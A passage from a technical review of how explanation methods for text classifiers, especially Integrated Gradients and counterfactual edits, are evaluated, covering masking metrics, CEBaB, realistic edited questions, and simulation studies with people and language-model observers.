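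However, the scoring would have to change. With the rule about order, deleting either planted token disables the rule, and the classifier falls back on the rest of the review. If it then predicts the other label, this single deletion is a valid and minimal counterfactual, but it would get only half marks because it includes only one of the two planted tokens.

### Several measures at once

Sun and colleagues tested explanations on four properties: faithfulness, agreement with words that people had marked, usefulness to another model, and complexity. They compared scores for single tokens, pairs of tokens and pairs of longer phrases, but didn't include counterfactuals. They used BERT and BART on SNLI and FEVER, a fact-checking dataset in which the model compares a claim with evidence.

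Masking a pair of phrases does more damage than masking a single token because the pair contains more words. Sun and colleagues' framework therefore makes every method mask the same number of words. A comparison of IG with counterfactuals would face the same problem, and someone could solve it by matching an edit that changes three words with IG's top three.

On comprehensiveness, single-token scores always beat a random choice, whether they came from IG, Shapley values or attention. Shapley values and attention generally did better than IG. On sufficiency, no method led consistently. (The paper's formula makes high sufficiency good, but its charts mark low values as better, so they presumably show how often the label changed.)

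These are IG's single-token results on the other three properties:

| | BERT, SNLI | BERT, FEVER | BART, SNLI | BART, FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people, IG | 70.7 | 61.1 | 70.4 | 57.6 |
| Agreement with people, random words | 76.3 | 63.1 | 73.3 | 60.9 |
| Gain for the second model, IG | 1.3 | 1.7 | 5.9 | 0.7 |
| Gain for the second model, Shapley values | 2.7 | 3.9 | 8.3 | 6.7 |
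| Complexity, IG | 1.91 | 2.57 | 1.94 | 3.19 |
| Complexity, random scores | 2.19 | 2.98 | 2.36 | 3.13 |

IG agreed with people less than random words did in all four cases. This concerns plausibility, so it doesn't contradict the result on comprehensiveness.

The "second model" in the table is another model of the same type, which Sun and colleagues trained to imitate the first model's predictions, with or without its explanations. The gain is how much the explanations raised the second model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy. IG helped a little every time, but the size of the gain depended on the format of the explanations. On SNLI, listing the important words after the text instead of marking them inside it raised the gain from 1.3 to 3.7 for BERT but lowered it from 5.9 to 2.3 for BART.

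Counterfactuals would be awkward to add to this test because an edited review that "would be labelled positive" reveals that the original was labelled negative. The second model could then predict the original label without learning anything about the first model. To prevent this, the researchers would have to show the second model explanations of some texts and test it on others.

Complexity uses entropy to measure how evenly the scores are spread, and lower values mean that a few words dominate. IG's scores were more concentrated than random ones in three of the four cases. When Dhaini and colleagues ran their toolkit on film reviews, IG did best on complexity, while DeepLIFT did best overall on faithfulness and SHAP on plausibility. An explanation that highlights only a few words is easier to read, but they may be the wrong words.

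### Predicting the answers to edited questions

*Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals* (Ye, Nair and Durrett, 2021) tests whether changing a word that an attribution highlights changes the model's answer, as readers often infer.

In one example, Ye and colleagues asked a RoBERTa model whether two films described in a short text were both documentaries. The model correctly said yes. IG gave high scores to "documentary" in both descriptions, so a reader would think the model had compared them. But when Ye and colleagues replaced "documentary" with "romance" in one or both descriptions, the model still said yes every time.

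They turned this into a test with three steps:

1. State a hypothesis, such as "the model compares the two properties".
2. Write realistic edits by hand and run the model on them to see whether the hypothesis holds.
3. Predict the result of step 2 from the attribution of the original text alone.

For the yes-or-no questions, they wrote four versions of each of 50 examples from HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require combining facts. They added up the attribution scores of the property words, such as "documentary". If the total was above a threshold, they predicted that the model would change its answer for at least one version. The model did so in 52% of cases.

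The second set used 50 "bridge" questions, which join two simpler questions. One bridge question asks what government position was held by a woman who played a particular film role. A model taking a shortcut would look for any woman with a government position. Ye and colleagues added sentences that answered only the simpler question, such as one about Hillary Clinton serving as secretary of state. They predicted that these sentences would mislead the model if the simpler question received a large share of the attribution.

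The third set used 276 questions from an adversarial version of SQuAD, another reading dataset, to which other researchers had already added misleading sentences. Here the prediction depended on the scores of the names and numbers in the question. If these scores were high, a misleading sentence about something else should not change the model's answer.

The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, with the AUC in brackets. The AUC is the probability, in percent, that a randomly chosen case where the hypothesis holds gets a higher total than a randomly chosen case where it doesn't, so random guessing would score 50.

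| Basis of the prediction | Yes-or-no | Bridge | Adversarial SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the commoner outcome | 52.0 | 56.0 | 52.1 |
| The model's confidence | 64.0 (49.8) | 66.0 (65.9) | 58.3 (57.8) |
| IG | 72.0 (75.2) | 72.0 (77.9) | 61.6 (61.1) |
| LIME | 72.0 (73.6) | 74.0 (71.4) | 67.7 (68.3) |
| SHAP | 72.0 (70.5) | 76.0 (75.0) | 65.9 (68.3) |
| Archipelago, pairwise | 56.0 (53.2) | 62.0 (57.5) | 58.6 (56.2) |
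| Attention attribution, pairwise | 66.0 (63.6) | 72.0 (79.1) | 69.4 (72.5) |
| Layer-wise attention attribution, pairwise | 84.0 (87.9) | 78.0 (81.7) | 70.0 (72.1) |

IG's scores contain information about untried edits. But the accuracy figures overstate how well every method works, because Ye and colleagues chose each threshold to give the best accuracy on the same examples. On the yes-or-no questions, the model's confidence had an AUC of 49.8, no better than chance, and still reached 64% accuracy. AUC is a safer measure because it doesn't depend on a chosen threshold. IG had the best AUC of the single-token methods on both sets of HotpotQA questions, but did worse than LIME and SHAP on SQuAD.

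The best method overall was the researchers' own, layer-wise attention attribution. Attention scores determine how much each token draws on every other token, so an attribution for one of them belongs to a pair of tokens. For the attention scores A in one layer, the method computes

$$A \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\alpha A)}{\partial A}\, d\alpha$$

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. This is IG with a zero baseline, applied to attention scores instead of embeddings. Its success therefore doesn't count against integrating gradients along a path. It counts against giving each word a single score when the model's answer depends on matching words in a question with words in a text.

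Ye and colleagues conclude that pairwise attributions suit reading comprehension better, but most of the support comes from their own method. On the yes-or-no questions, the other two pairwise methods did worse than IG. With only 50 examples, the gap between 84% and 72% is six questions. Ye and colleagues found their method's lead over IG statistically significant on the yes-or-no questions and on SQuAD, but not on the bridge questions.

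Sun and colleagues used the same method for their IG-based scores of token pairs, and it did badly in their tests. On comprehensiveness, it mostly did worse than choosing pairs at random. The tasks differ, so the results don't contradict each other, but they are a good reason not to assume that masking tests and realistic edits measure the same thing.

We could also apply this test to counterfactual explanations. If the smallest edit that changes the answer replaces "documentary", we would predict that the model compares the properties. But the comparison would be uneven, because the test consists of predicting the model's answers on edited texts, and a counterfactual search already runs the model on such texts. Running the model on the four versions would give perfect accuracy. The test is informative about explanations that have to generalise to inputs nobody has tried.

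Ye and colleagues also found that changing the order of the paragraphs often changed the model's answer, probably because the model favored answers near the beginning. None of the attributions could show this dependence, because highlighting words doesn't reveal that their position mattered.

### Letting an editor refill the highlighted words

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh came closest to putting attributions on the same scale as counterfactuals. They masked the words that an attribution method ranked highest and had an editor fill the gaps to change the label. If the method has found the words that the label depends on, replacing only a few of them should be enough to change the label.

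They fine-tuned the three language models in the out-of-distribution table above as editors. Each one learned to restore texts with 5% to 50% of their tokens masked, given the correct label. In the test, they instead gave the editor Gemma's second most likely label. They masked the top 10% of tokens first, then the top 20%, and so on until Gemma's label changed or half the text was masked.

These are the results for 200 SST-2 sentences with the fine-tuned Gemma and the smallest editor. The last column is calculated from the other two, as explained below.

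| Method that chose the words | Average share masked | Flip rate | Average share masked when the label changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 33.5% | 67.5% | 26% |
| Erasure, one word at a time | 35.5% | 56.5% | 24% |
| Gradient times input | 40.5% | 32.0% | 20% |
| KernelSHAP | 44.1% | 22.0% | 23% |
| Random choice | 44.6% | 22.5% | 26% |
| IG | 45.7% | 18.5% | 27% |

IG did slightly worse than choosing words at random, but the difference of four percentage points in flip rate amounts to only eight sentences and could easily be chance. Across the three datasets and three editors, IG masked a smaller share of words on average than random choice in five settings, a larger share in three and the same share in one. With the instruction-tuned Gemma, IG did somewhat better than random on IMDB, a set of longer film reviews, with flip rates 5.5 to 7.5 percentage points higher.

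The average share masked is hard to interpret because the test stops at 50% and records 50% for any sentence whose label never changes. For IG, 81.5% of the sentences never changed label, and they contribute 40.75 points to the average of 45.7. The other 18.5% contribute 4.95 points, so they needed about 27% masking on average, compared with 26% for gradient norm. Nearly all of the difference between the two methods therefore comes from how often the editor changed the label, which makes the flip rate the more useful column.

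The flip rates are also low for an editor that is given the target label and may rewrite half the sentence. MiCE changed the label of every film review tested, even with randomly chosen masks, although it had more attempts and longer texts. A stronger editor might shrink the differences between attribution methods.

There are reasons to doubt that IG is really no better than chance here. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used a zero baseline, but Gemma, like Llama, rescales vectors inside its layers, which can make gradients very large near zero. They also used only five steps, far fewer than IG usually needs.

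How they combined the scores may matter most. To explain why Gemma chose one label over another, they could simply have subtracted the alternative label's scores from the chosen label's. For IG and KernelSHAP, they first divided each set of scores by its length:

$$S = \frac{S^{\text{chosen}}}{\lVert S^{\text{chosen}}\rVert} - \frac{S^{\text{other}}}{\lVert S^{\text{other}}\rVert}$$

Suppose two words score 4 and 2 for the chosen label, and 2 and 1 for the other. Plain subtraction gives 2 and 1, so the first word did more to favour the chosen label. But after the division, both sets of scores become 0.89 and 0.45, so subtraction gives zero for both words and no longer ranks them. With real scores, small errors would remain and decide the order. This could easily happen with a zero baseline, because moving from a meaningless input to a real review may raise the scores of both label words together.

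The results fit this explanation. Gradient norm, gradient times input and erasure used plain subtraction, and all beat random choice with every editor on both film-review datasets. IG and KernelSHAP used the division and stayed within 1.6 points of random. KernelSHAP doesn't use IG's path or its five steps, so these can't explain its result. But it might have failed for some other reason, such as too few samples, so the pattern doesn't prove that the division is at fault. Repeating the test with plain subtraction would be easy.

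Even a well-configured IG might score lower than gradient norm on this test. Choosing words to edit requires finding where a change would move the output, while IG divides up the existing difference between the outputs for the input and the baseline. In the toy model, "good" can have an IG score of zero although replacing it changes the label. A low score on this test would therefore be a reason for caution about using IG to choose words to edit, but it wouldn't show that IG had divided the difference wrongly.

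The results conflict with the masking tests, where IG beat random choice for BERT, BART and six larger models. The conflict could come from different IG settings or from the difference between masking and editing. To separate these explanations, someone would have to run the same version of IG on the same model in both tests.

### Measuring the effect of a concept

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark built from edits written by people. Crowdworkers started from 2,299 restaurant reviews and changed one aspect at a time (food, service, ambiance or noise). For example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" might become "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter". The full collection has 15,089 texts, and in 99% of the edits, most of the people who checked them agreed that the aspect had changed as intended.

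To find the true effect of the food on a classifier, one runs it on both reviews and subtracts. An explanation method has to estimate that effect without seeing the edited review. Its error is

$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,\,x') \in D} \mathrm{Dist}\big(f(x') - f(x),\; E(x, c')\big)$$

where D is the set of pairs, x′ is the edited review, c′ is the new state of the aspect, such as "food: negative", and E is the method's estimate. If the classifier's rating falls from four stars to two and the method predicts a fall of 1.5, the error is half a star. The benchmark does this with the probabilities of all five ratings, and measures the distance in three ways that give different weight to the direction and the size of the effect.

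The edits also show that service affects a BERT classifier's ratings more than people's. Changing the service from bad to good raised people's ratings by 0.98 stars on average and the classifier's by 1.42. The same change to food had a similar effect on both, raising people's ratings by 1.84 stars and the classifier's by 1.90.

Abraham and colleagues tested six methods that explain predictions in terms of concepts, along with a simple baseline. The baseline finds another real review with the right combination of aspects, such as bad food, good decor and bad service, and uses it as the counterfactual in place of an edited text. It was the best at capturing both the direction and the size of the concepts' effects on predictions. Only one method, which removes a concept from the model's internal vectors, matched it on direction.

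That is encouraging for counterfactuals, since even a text by a different customer about a different restaurant predicted the classifier's behaviour better than most of the alternatives. But the baseline also used more information than some of the other methods, including which way the aspect would change and a separate classifier's predictions for the other aspects. The matched reviews also aren't close to the originals, so they wouldn't count as counterfactual explanations.

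Abraham and colleagues mention IG but don't test it, and there is no obvious way to do so. IG scores words, so a test would require deciding which words belong to the food. In "excellent lobster and decor", "excellent" describes both the food and the ambiance. The scores are also relative to the baseline, so at best they estimate what would happen if the review didn't mention the food, rather than if it described the food as terrible.

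Using the edited review as IG's baseline would solve both problems, but it would give IG the text whose effect it is supposed to predict. By completeness, the scores would then add up to the exact difference between the two outputs, and IG's error would be almost zero for that reason alone.

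## Which explanations help people predict or change a model's output?

In a simulation test, people, or other models standing in for them, read an explanation and use their own judgment to predict what the model being explained will output. The explanation is useful if it makes their predictions more accurate. Ye and colleagues instead predicted a model's answers by applying a fixed rule to attribution scores.

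Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim described two versions of the test in 2017. In forward simulation, people see a new text and predict the model's output for it. In counterfactual simulation, they see a text, the model's output for it and an edited copy of the text, and predict the output for the edited copy. "Counterfactual" here refers to the edited copy, so the explanation being tested can be of any kind, including IG scores.

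### Controls and leaks

Suppose a classifier labels 90% of film reviews correctly. Someone who ignores the classifier and labels each review by its real sentiment will predict the classifier's output 90% of the time. If people who see IG highlights also score 90%, the highlights may not have helped them. A study therefore needs a control group that sees the same examples without explanations. Choosing test texts so that the model mislabels half of them also helps, because the correct label then predicts the model's output no better than a coin toss.

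Even with a control, an explanation can reveal the answer. If people see signed IG scores for the text whose label they have to predict, they can add up the scores and nearly work out the label, because of completeness. A counterfactual explanation also reveals the label, as it would have in Sun and colleagues' test with a second model. *Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) describes an extreme case in which a method highlights the first word of a text for one label and the second word for the other. Anyone who knows this code can predict every label without learning anything about how the model works.

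The usual remedy is to explain some texts and test people on others. Counterfactual simulation does this by testing people on an edited copy of the explained text, but a counterfactual explanation can still reveal the answer if its edit resembles the one in the test. Someone who knows that the model labels "I hated the movie" negative can easily guess its label for "I hated the film". To compare IG with counterfactuals fairly, researchers would need test edits that change different words from those changed in the explanations.

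### Word scores or a path across the boundary?

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested five explanation methods on people, including one attribution method, LIME, and one that shows counterfactual edits. It did not test IG, so the comparison is only indirect evidence about IG.

Decision Boundary, a counterfactual method, makes 10,000 random variations of a review by swapping words for others with similar embeddings. It keeps the variations that the classifier gives the other label and picks the one with the fewest changed words. People then see the swaps one at a time, with the classifier's score after each. If there are more than four swaps, they see only the last four.

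The other three methods were Anchor, which lists words that make the prediction very likely to stay the same; Prototype, which shows a similar training example; and Composite, which combines the other four methods.

The 32 participants, undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, gave 2,166 responses. About half were about sentences from film reviews, which the classifier labelled with 81% accuracy, and the rest were about a table of personal data used to predict income. In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples and predicted the classifier's labels for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the labels for the same new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the classifier's labels for edited inputs, first without and then with explanations of the original inputs.

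On the film reviews, participants' average accuracy without explanations was 62.7%. These are the changes after they saw explanations, for both tests together:

| Explanation | Change in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | −8.6 to +10.6 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | −7.7 to +11.1 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | −6.0 to +13.4 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | −15.2 to +11.3 |
| Composite | +3.8 | −7.3 to +14.9 |

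Every interval includes zero, and the intervals are too wide for LIME's three-point lead over Decision Boundary to be meaningful. Either method could have raised accuracy by eight points without the study detecting it, so the results don't show that the two are equally useful, or that they are useless. Narrowing an interval from ten points either side to three would take about eleven times as much data.

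Hase and Bansal found two clear improvements. LIME raised people's accuracy by 11.3 points on the income data, and Prototype raised it by 9.5 points in counterfactual simulation across both kinds of data. They made 20 comparisons, so about one would probably have looked significant by chance. Prototype also explained a different classifier, which classified inputs by their similarity to training examples and may have been easier to predict.

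One test item shows why a single edited example may not help. The classifier labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive. Participants had to predict its label after "bittersweet", "rich" and "human" were replaced with "teary", "vibrant" and "devoid". The classifier labelled this version negative. Decision Boundary showed that the classifier also labelled "A sappy film, simple in link but unique with human events" negative, but it is hard to infer from that how it would treat "teary" or "devoid". LIME did no better, because it gave tiny weights to all three replaced words. Only 7 of 13 responses were correct after participants saw the explanations.

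A reviewer wouldn't write "simple in link," and an editor like MiCE would probably have produced a more natural sentence. The study therefore provides little evidence about how much people would learn from good counterfactual edits.

Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the classifier gave its label. On film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. Hase and Bansal therefore found no evidence that people can tell which explanations will help them. This is a good reason to be suspicious of studies that only ask people which explanation they prefer.

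### Changing the answer by hand

Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, tested whether IG helps people predict and change a model's output. The models had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. People get only about 60% of these right, compared with 89.8% for a BERT classifier and 87.8% for a linear model that gives each word a fixed weight. Participants therefore had few useful beliefs of their own about how to spot a fake review.

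Each of the 173 participants worked through 20 training reviews and ten test reviews:

1. Guess whether the model labelled the review genuine or fake.
2. See the model's label and confidence. During training, also see the important words highlighted.
3. Edit the review for up to three minutes to lower the model's confidence, without changing what it says about the stay. The label and confidence update after each edit, and during training so do the highlights.

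Participants saw one test review after every two training reviews, so they didn't have to remember the highlights for long. The highlights couldn't reveal the answer because participants always guessed before seeing them.

For BERT, Arora and colleagues compared LIME and IG with highlights from a linear imitation of BERT. To make the imitation, they had BERT label 13,700 other hotel reviews and trained a linear model on those labels. It agreed with BERT on 88.2% of them. One group saw the highlights from this imitation, and another also saw a list of its 20 strongest cue words for each label. These are the average results, in percent for guesses and flipped labels and in percentage points for confidence:

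| Model and explanation | Correct guesses | Labels flipped, training | Labels flipped, test | Fall in confidence, training | Fall in confidence, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, none | 53.1 | 8.2 | 15.0 | 8.0 | 5.9 |
| Linear model, its own weights | 54.5 | 36.7 | 16.0 | 21.3 | 8.9 |
| BERT, none | 57.1 | 15.0 | 12.4 | 10.7 | 9.2 |
| BERT, LIME | 56.4 | 14.4 | 7.7 | 10.2 | 6.1 |
| BERT, IG | 56.6 | 23.6 | 13.6 | 16.5 | 10.4 |
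| BERT, linear imitation | 60.5 | 32.2 | 21.3 | 22.6 | 14.9 |
| BERT, linear imitation and cue words | 55.7 | 40.6 | 31.6 | 29.9 | 23.6 |

No explanation clearly improved people's guesses, not even the linear model's own weights, which describe that model completely. People would have had to remember the weights of many words and add them in their heads, so failing to predict a model's output doesn't mean its explanation was wrong.

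IG helped people change BERT's label, but only while they could see the highlights. During training, the IG group flipped 23.6% of the labels, compared with 15.0% for the control group. At test, without the highlights, its estimated advantage was only 1.2 points, with an interval from −6.7 to 9.1. LIME didn't help in either phase.

The cue words had the clearest effect, raising the share of flipped labels at test by 18.7 points (interval 10.8 to 26.6). The imitation's highlights alone raised it by 7.3 points, but the interval just includes zero. The linear model's own weights increased the fall in confidence at test by 2.9 points. Arora and colleagues describe this gain as significant in their text, but its interval also just includes zero.

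The success of the cue words doesn't prove that a linear imitation describes BERT better than IG does. The list applied to every review, whereas people who saw IG had to work out general patterns from 20 examples. The list also offered words to add, while IG can highlight only words already in the review. About 18% of the insertions at test contained a cue word. A fairer comparison would be to average IG scores over thousands of reviews and give people a list of the words with the highest and lowest averages.

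A counterfactual explanation also shows which words to put in, so it might do well on this task. Arora and colleagues didn't test one, but their participants were in effect writing counterfactuals by hand and checking each attempt against the model. IG was a reasonable guide to where to edit. The top fifth of words by IG score received 46% of all substitutions, and editing them lowered BERT's confidence more than editing the words LIME highlighted.

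### When IG did help people predict

González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, found large benefits from IG. Participants read a passage and a question, and marked the words in the passage that they expected a model to give as its answer. The researchers used two BERT models, one trained normally and one trained to ignore the question's meaning and pick the first place in the passage where the question's last word appears.

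The explanations highlighted the ten words with the highest scores, and participants could see them while predicting. After each prediction, they saw the model's real answer. Some passages also contained misleading sentences, which often fool models but rarely fool people. The table shows how often participants predicted the model's answer:

| Model and passages | No explanation | IG | Plain gradients |
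|---|---|---|---|
| Last-word model, ordinary passages | 16% | 58% | 69% |
| Last-word model, misleading sentences | 12% | 63% | 72% |
| Ordinary model, ordinary passages | 45% | 84% | 79% |
| Ordinary model, misleading sentences | 38% | 52% | 49% |

IG beat the control significantly in every row. The comparison with plain gradients is less reliable, because González and colleagues dropped the first 15 of each person's 35 answers after noticing that accuracy with explanations rose at around that point. If those answers are included, plain gradients beat IG in all four rows. IG's figures are then 34%, 36%, 71% and 46%, which are still above the control's, though not significantly in the last row.

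One reason IG helped here and not at test in the hotel study is that the highlights stayed on the screen. The model's answer was part of the passage, so the highlights could show people where it was. The highlights can still include the answer when both methods always highlight ten words, although González and colleagues argue that the fixed number controls for this. The hotel study also found that IG helped while people could see its explanations, so the two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest.

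Another reason may be belief bias, the tendency to judge a claim by whether one already believes it instead of by the argument for it. For example, people often reject the argument "no animals can fly, and birds are animals, so birds can't fly", but they are more willing to accept the same argument about cats, even though both are equally valid.

In a simulation test, belief bias makes people predict the correct answer to the question instead of the model's answer. When participants predicted the last-word model without explanations, they marked the correct answer 48% of the time and the model's answer only 16% of the time. With IG highlights, they marked the correct answer 22% of the time and the model's answer 58%. The highlights gave them a reason to abandon a strong but mistaken expectation. In the hotel study, people had little idea which reviews were fake, so they had no strong expectation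 to correct.

The models also differed in how hard they were for people to learn. Someone could notice the rule "it picks the last word of the question" after a few highlighted examples and then apply it everywhere. BERT's judgement of hotel reviews probably rests on many weak associations, and each highlighted review shows at most a few of them.

González and colleagues criticise Hase and Bansal for hiding explanations during the test, because people can't learn a complicated model from so few examples. This is a fair reason not to treat Hase and Bansal's null results as proof that explanations are useless. But predictions are useful mainly for texts that nobody has run through the model yet, and those texts have no IG scores to show. Computing IG scores requires running the model, so anyone who has them can look up the output.

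In a second experiment, people tried to choose the better of two models from their highlights. When one was the last-word model, they chose correctly 95% of the time with IG and 89% with plain gradients. When the weaker model was a small version of BERT with ordinary training, they chose correctly 85% of the time with plain gradients but only 52% with IG, which is close to guessing. In half of their comments on the IG version, people complained of irrelevant words. González and colleagues acknowledge that IG may still have been more faithful. The two models may have relied on such words, and the participants, who were not experts, may not have known how to interpret them.

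### Models as students

A person can study only a few dozen explanations in an experiment, so Pruthi and colleagues used models, which can learn from thousands. They trained "student" models to imitate a "teacher", a BERT classifier for film reviews. Some students also trained on the teacher's explanations, which marked the top 10% of words in each training review. No student had explanations at test time, so an explanation method couldn't succeed by leaking the label.

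The researchers used the highlighted words in two ways. They either trained the student to direct its attention to those words, or gave it the second task of predicting which words the explanation had highlighted. The table shows how often two of the students agreed with the teacher:

| Highlighted words | BERT student, trained attention, 2,000 reviews | LSTM student, second task, 4,000 reviews |
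|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6% | 71.1% |
| Random | 92.4% | 75.8% |
| Words that only encode the label | 88.3% | 77.4% |
| LIME | 92.6% | 77.1% |
| IG | 93.6% | 78.8% |
| The teacher's attention | 95.2% | 78.1% |

(An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time.)

IG was among the best methods throughout the study, though usually behind attention for BERT students. The BERT student gained one point with IG, a small but statistically significant improvement. The LSTM student gained 7.7 points with IG, but it also gained 6.3 with highlights that only encoded the label, so most of the improvement must have come from having a second task rather than from IG's choice of words. Pruthi and colleagues conclude that such trivial highlights don't beat the control, which is true of the BERT student in the table but not of the LSTM.

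The results also differ from those of the word-removal tests. In the same paper, LIME had the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency but was among the least useful to students. Pruthi and colleagues point out that LIME fits its scores to the model's outputs on altered texts much like those in the removal tests. Comprehensiveness is therefore a poor basis for choosing a method to teach a model's general behaviour.

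Pruthi and colleagues tested whether explanations that help a student model also help people. They gave 30 crowdworkers 40 reviews with highlighted words and asked them to predict the teacher model's labels for 20 more. The teacher was wrong on half of the reviews. Accuracy was 68% with LIME, 69% with attention and 75% with random words. None of the differences was significant, but with ten people per group, only a very large effect would have been. Attention was the best method for most student models, yet it showed no sign of helping people. The experiment did not test IG. It also had no group without highlights, so the random highlights may themselves have helped or hindered people.

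### Language models as observers

Newer studies often replace people with a language model that uses the explanation to predict another model's answer. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had GPT-5-mini predict the answers of three small open models, using 1,204 pairs of questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini received a model's answer to the first question, with or without an explanation, and predicted the same model's answer to the second. The second question was about the same passage but wasn't an edited version of the first, so this is a looser test than most counterfactual simulation.

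The attributions came from MExGen, a method that removes parts of the input and measures how the output changes. A template turned the highest-scoring sentence or word into a statement such as "The model mainly relies on the sentence ...". The table shows the change in how often GPT-5-mini predicted the answer exactly, in percentage points:

| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
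| Top sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Top sentence and top word | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Top word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Top evidence, reworded by a language model | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| The model's own explanation, written after answering | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| The model's own reasoning, written before answering | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

Hong and Roth conclude that sentences give an observer the context that single words lack. People usually display IG scores word by word, but they can just as easily add them up over sentences.

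But the prompts printed in the paper don't include the passage. If GPT-5-mini couldn't see the passage, a quoted sentence gave it some of the text the model answered from, while a single word gave it almost none. For Llama, naming a random sentence raised accuracy by 4.5 points, compared with 16.9 for the top sentence, so the attribution did add something. Even this comparison isn't conclusive, because the question writers may have kept returning to the same few informative sentences.

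Naming the top word as well as the top sentence roughly halved the gain for Llama, which is also odd because the observer had lost no information. When DeepSeek-R1 was the observer, naming the top sentence raised accuracy for Llama by only 3.9 points. Effects that depend this much on wording and the observer may not carry over to people.

The gains from the models' own reasoning held up better, at 17.9 points with DeepSeek-R1. But much of this reasoning isn't specific to the model that wrote it. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of Llama's answers by 24.0 points and predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. About three quarters of the benefit may therefore come from help with the passage rather than from an explanation of Llama.

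### Confidence without accuracy

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) studied explanations that models write in their own words. GPT-4 wrote that a bacon sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca because most people in Morocco are Muslim and don't commonly eat pork. A reader would infer that GPT-4 would also describe pork belly as hard to find there, but when asked, it gave the opposite answer.

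Chen and colleagues score explanations on two measures. Precision is how often the model's answers to related questions match what people infer from the explanation, and generality is how varied those questions are. Precision was about 80% on yes-or-no questions, where guessing would give 50%. It did not correlate with how plausible people found the explanations.

Researchers could also use these measures to compare counterfactual explanations with IG. A valid text counterfactual always gives the correct output for the one edit it shows, if the model's output doesn't vary between runs. But it may support few inferences about other texts, which would make it precise but not very general. For IG, researchers would first have to decide what readers may infer from a score, and the impossibility theorems show that no rule for interpreting the scores works for every model.

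Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, compared how well people and language models predict GPT-4's answers. The 28 human participants saw a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted its answer to an altered question, such as "Do some birds fly?" instead of "Do all birds fly?". Seeing GPT-4's explanation raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

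The paper calls this an improvement, but with about 700 predictions in each condition, chance could easily produce a difference of two points. Accuracy depended far more on the choice of test questions. Without explanations, it ranged from 36% for questions that reversed an assumption in the original to 82% for questions that changed a word such as "all".

The language models seemed to benefit much more. Explanations raised the weaker observer's accuracy by about 31 points on average and the stronger one's by about 15. Part of this gain may come from answering more often rather than predicting better. On one set of questions, the weaker observer was right only 40.5% of the time without explanations, which is worse than guessing, probably because it could decline to answer while people always had to guess. On the items that people also saw, the language model's predictions matched theirs only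 about 60% of the time.

A persuasive explanation can lead people to change a correct prediction to a wrong one. Hong and Roth illustrate this with a comment from a participant who read GPT-4's explanation comparing mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. The participant inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Such an explanation would appear successful in a study that measured only confidence.
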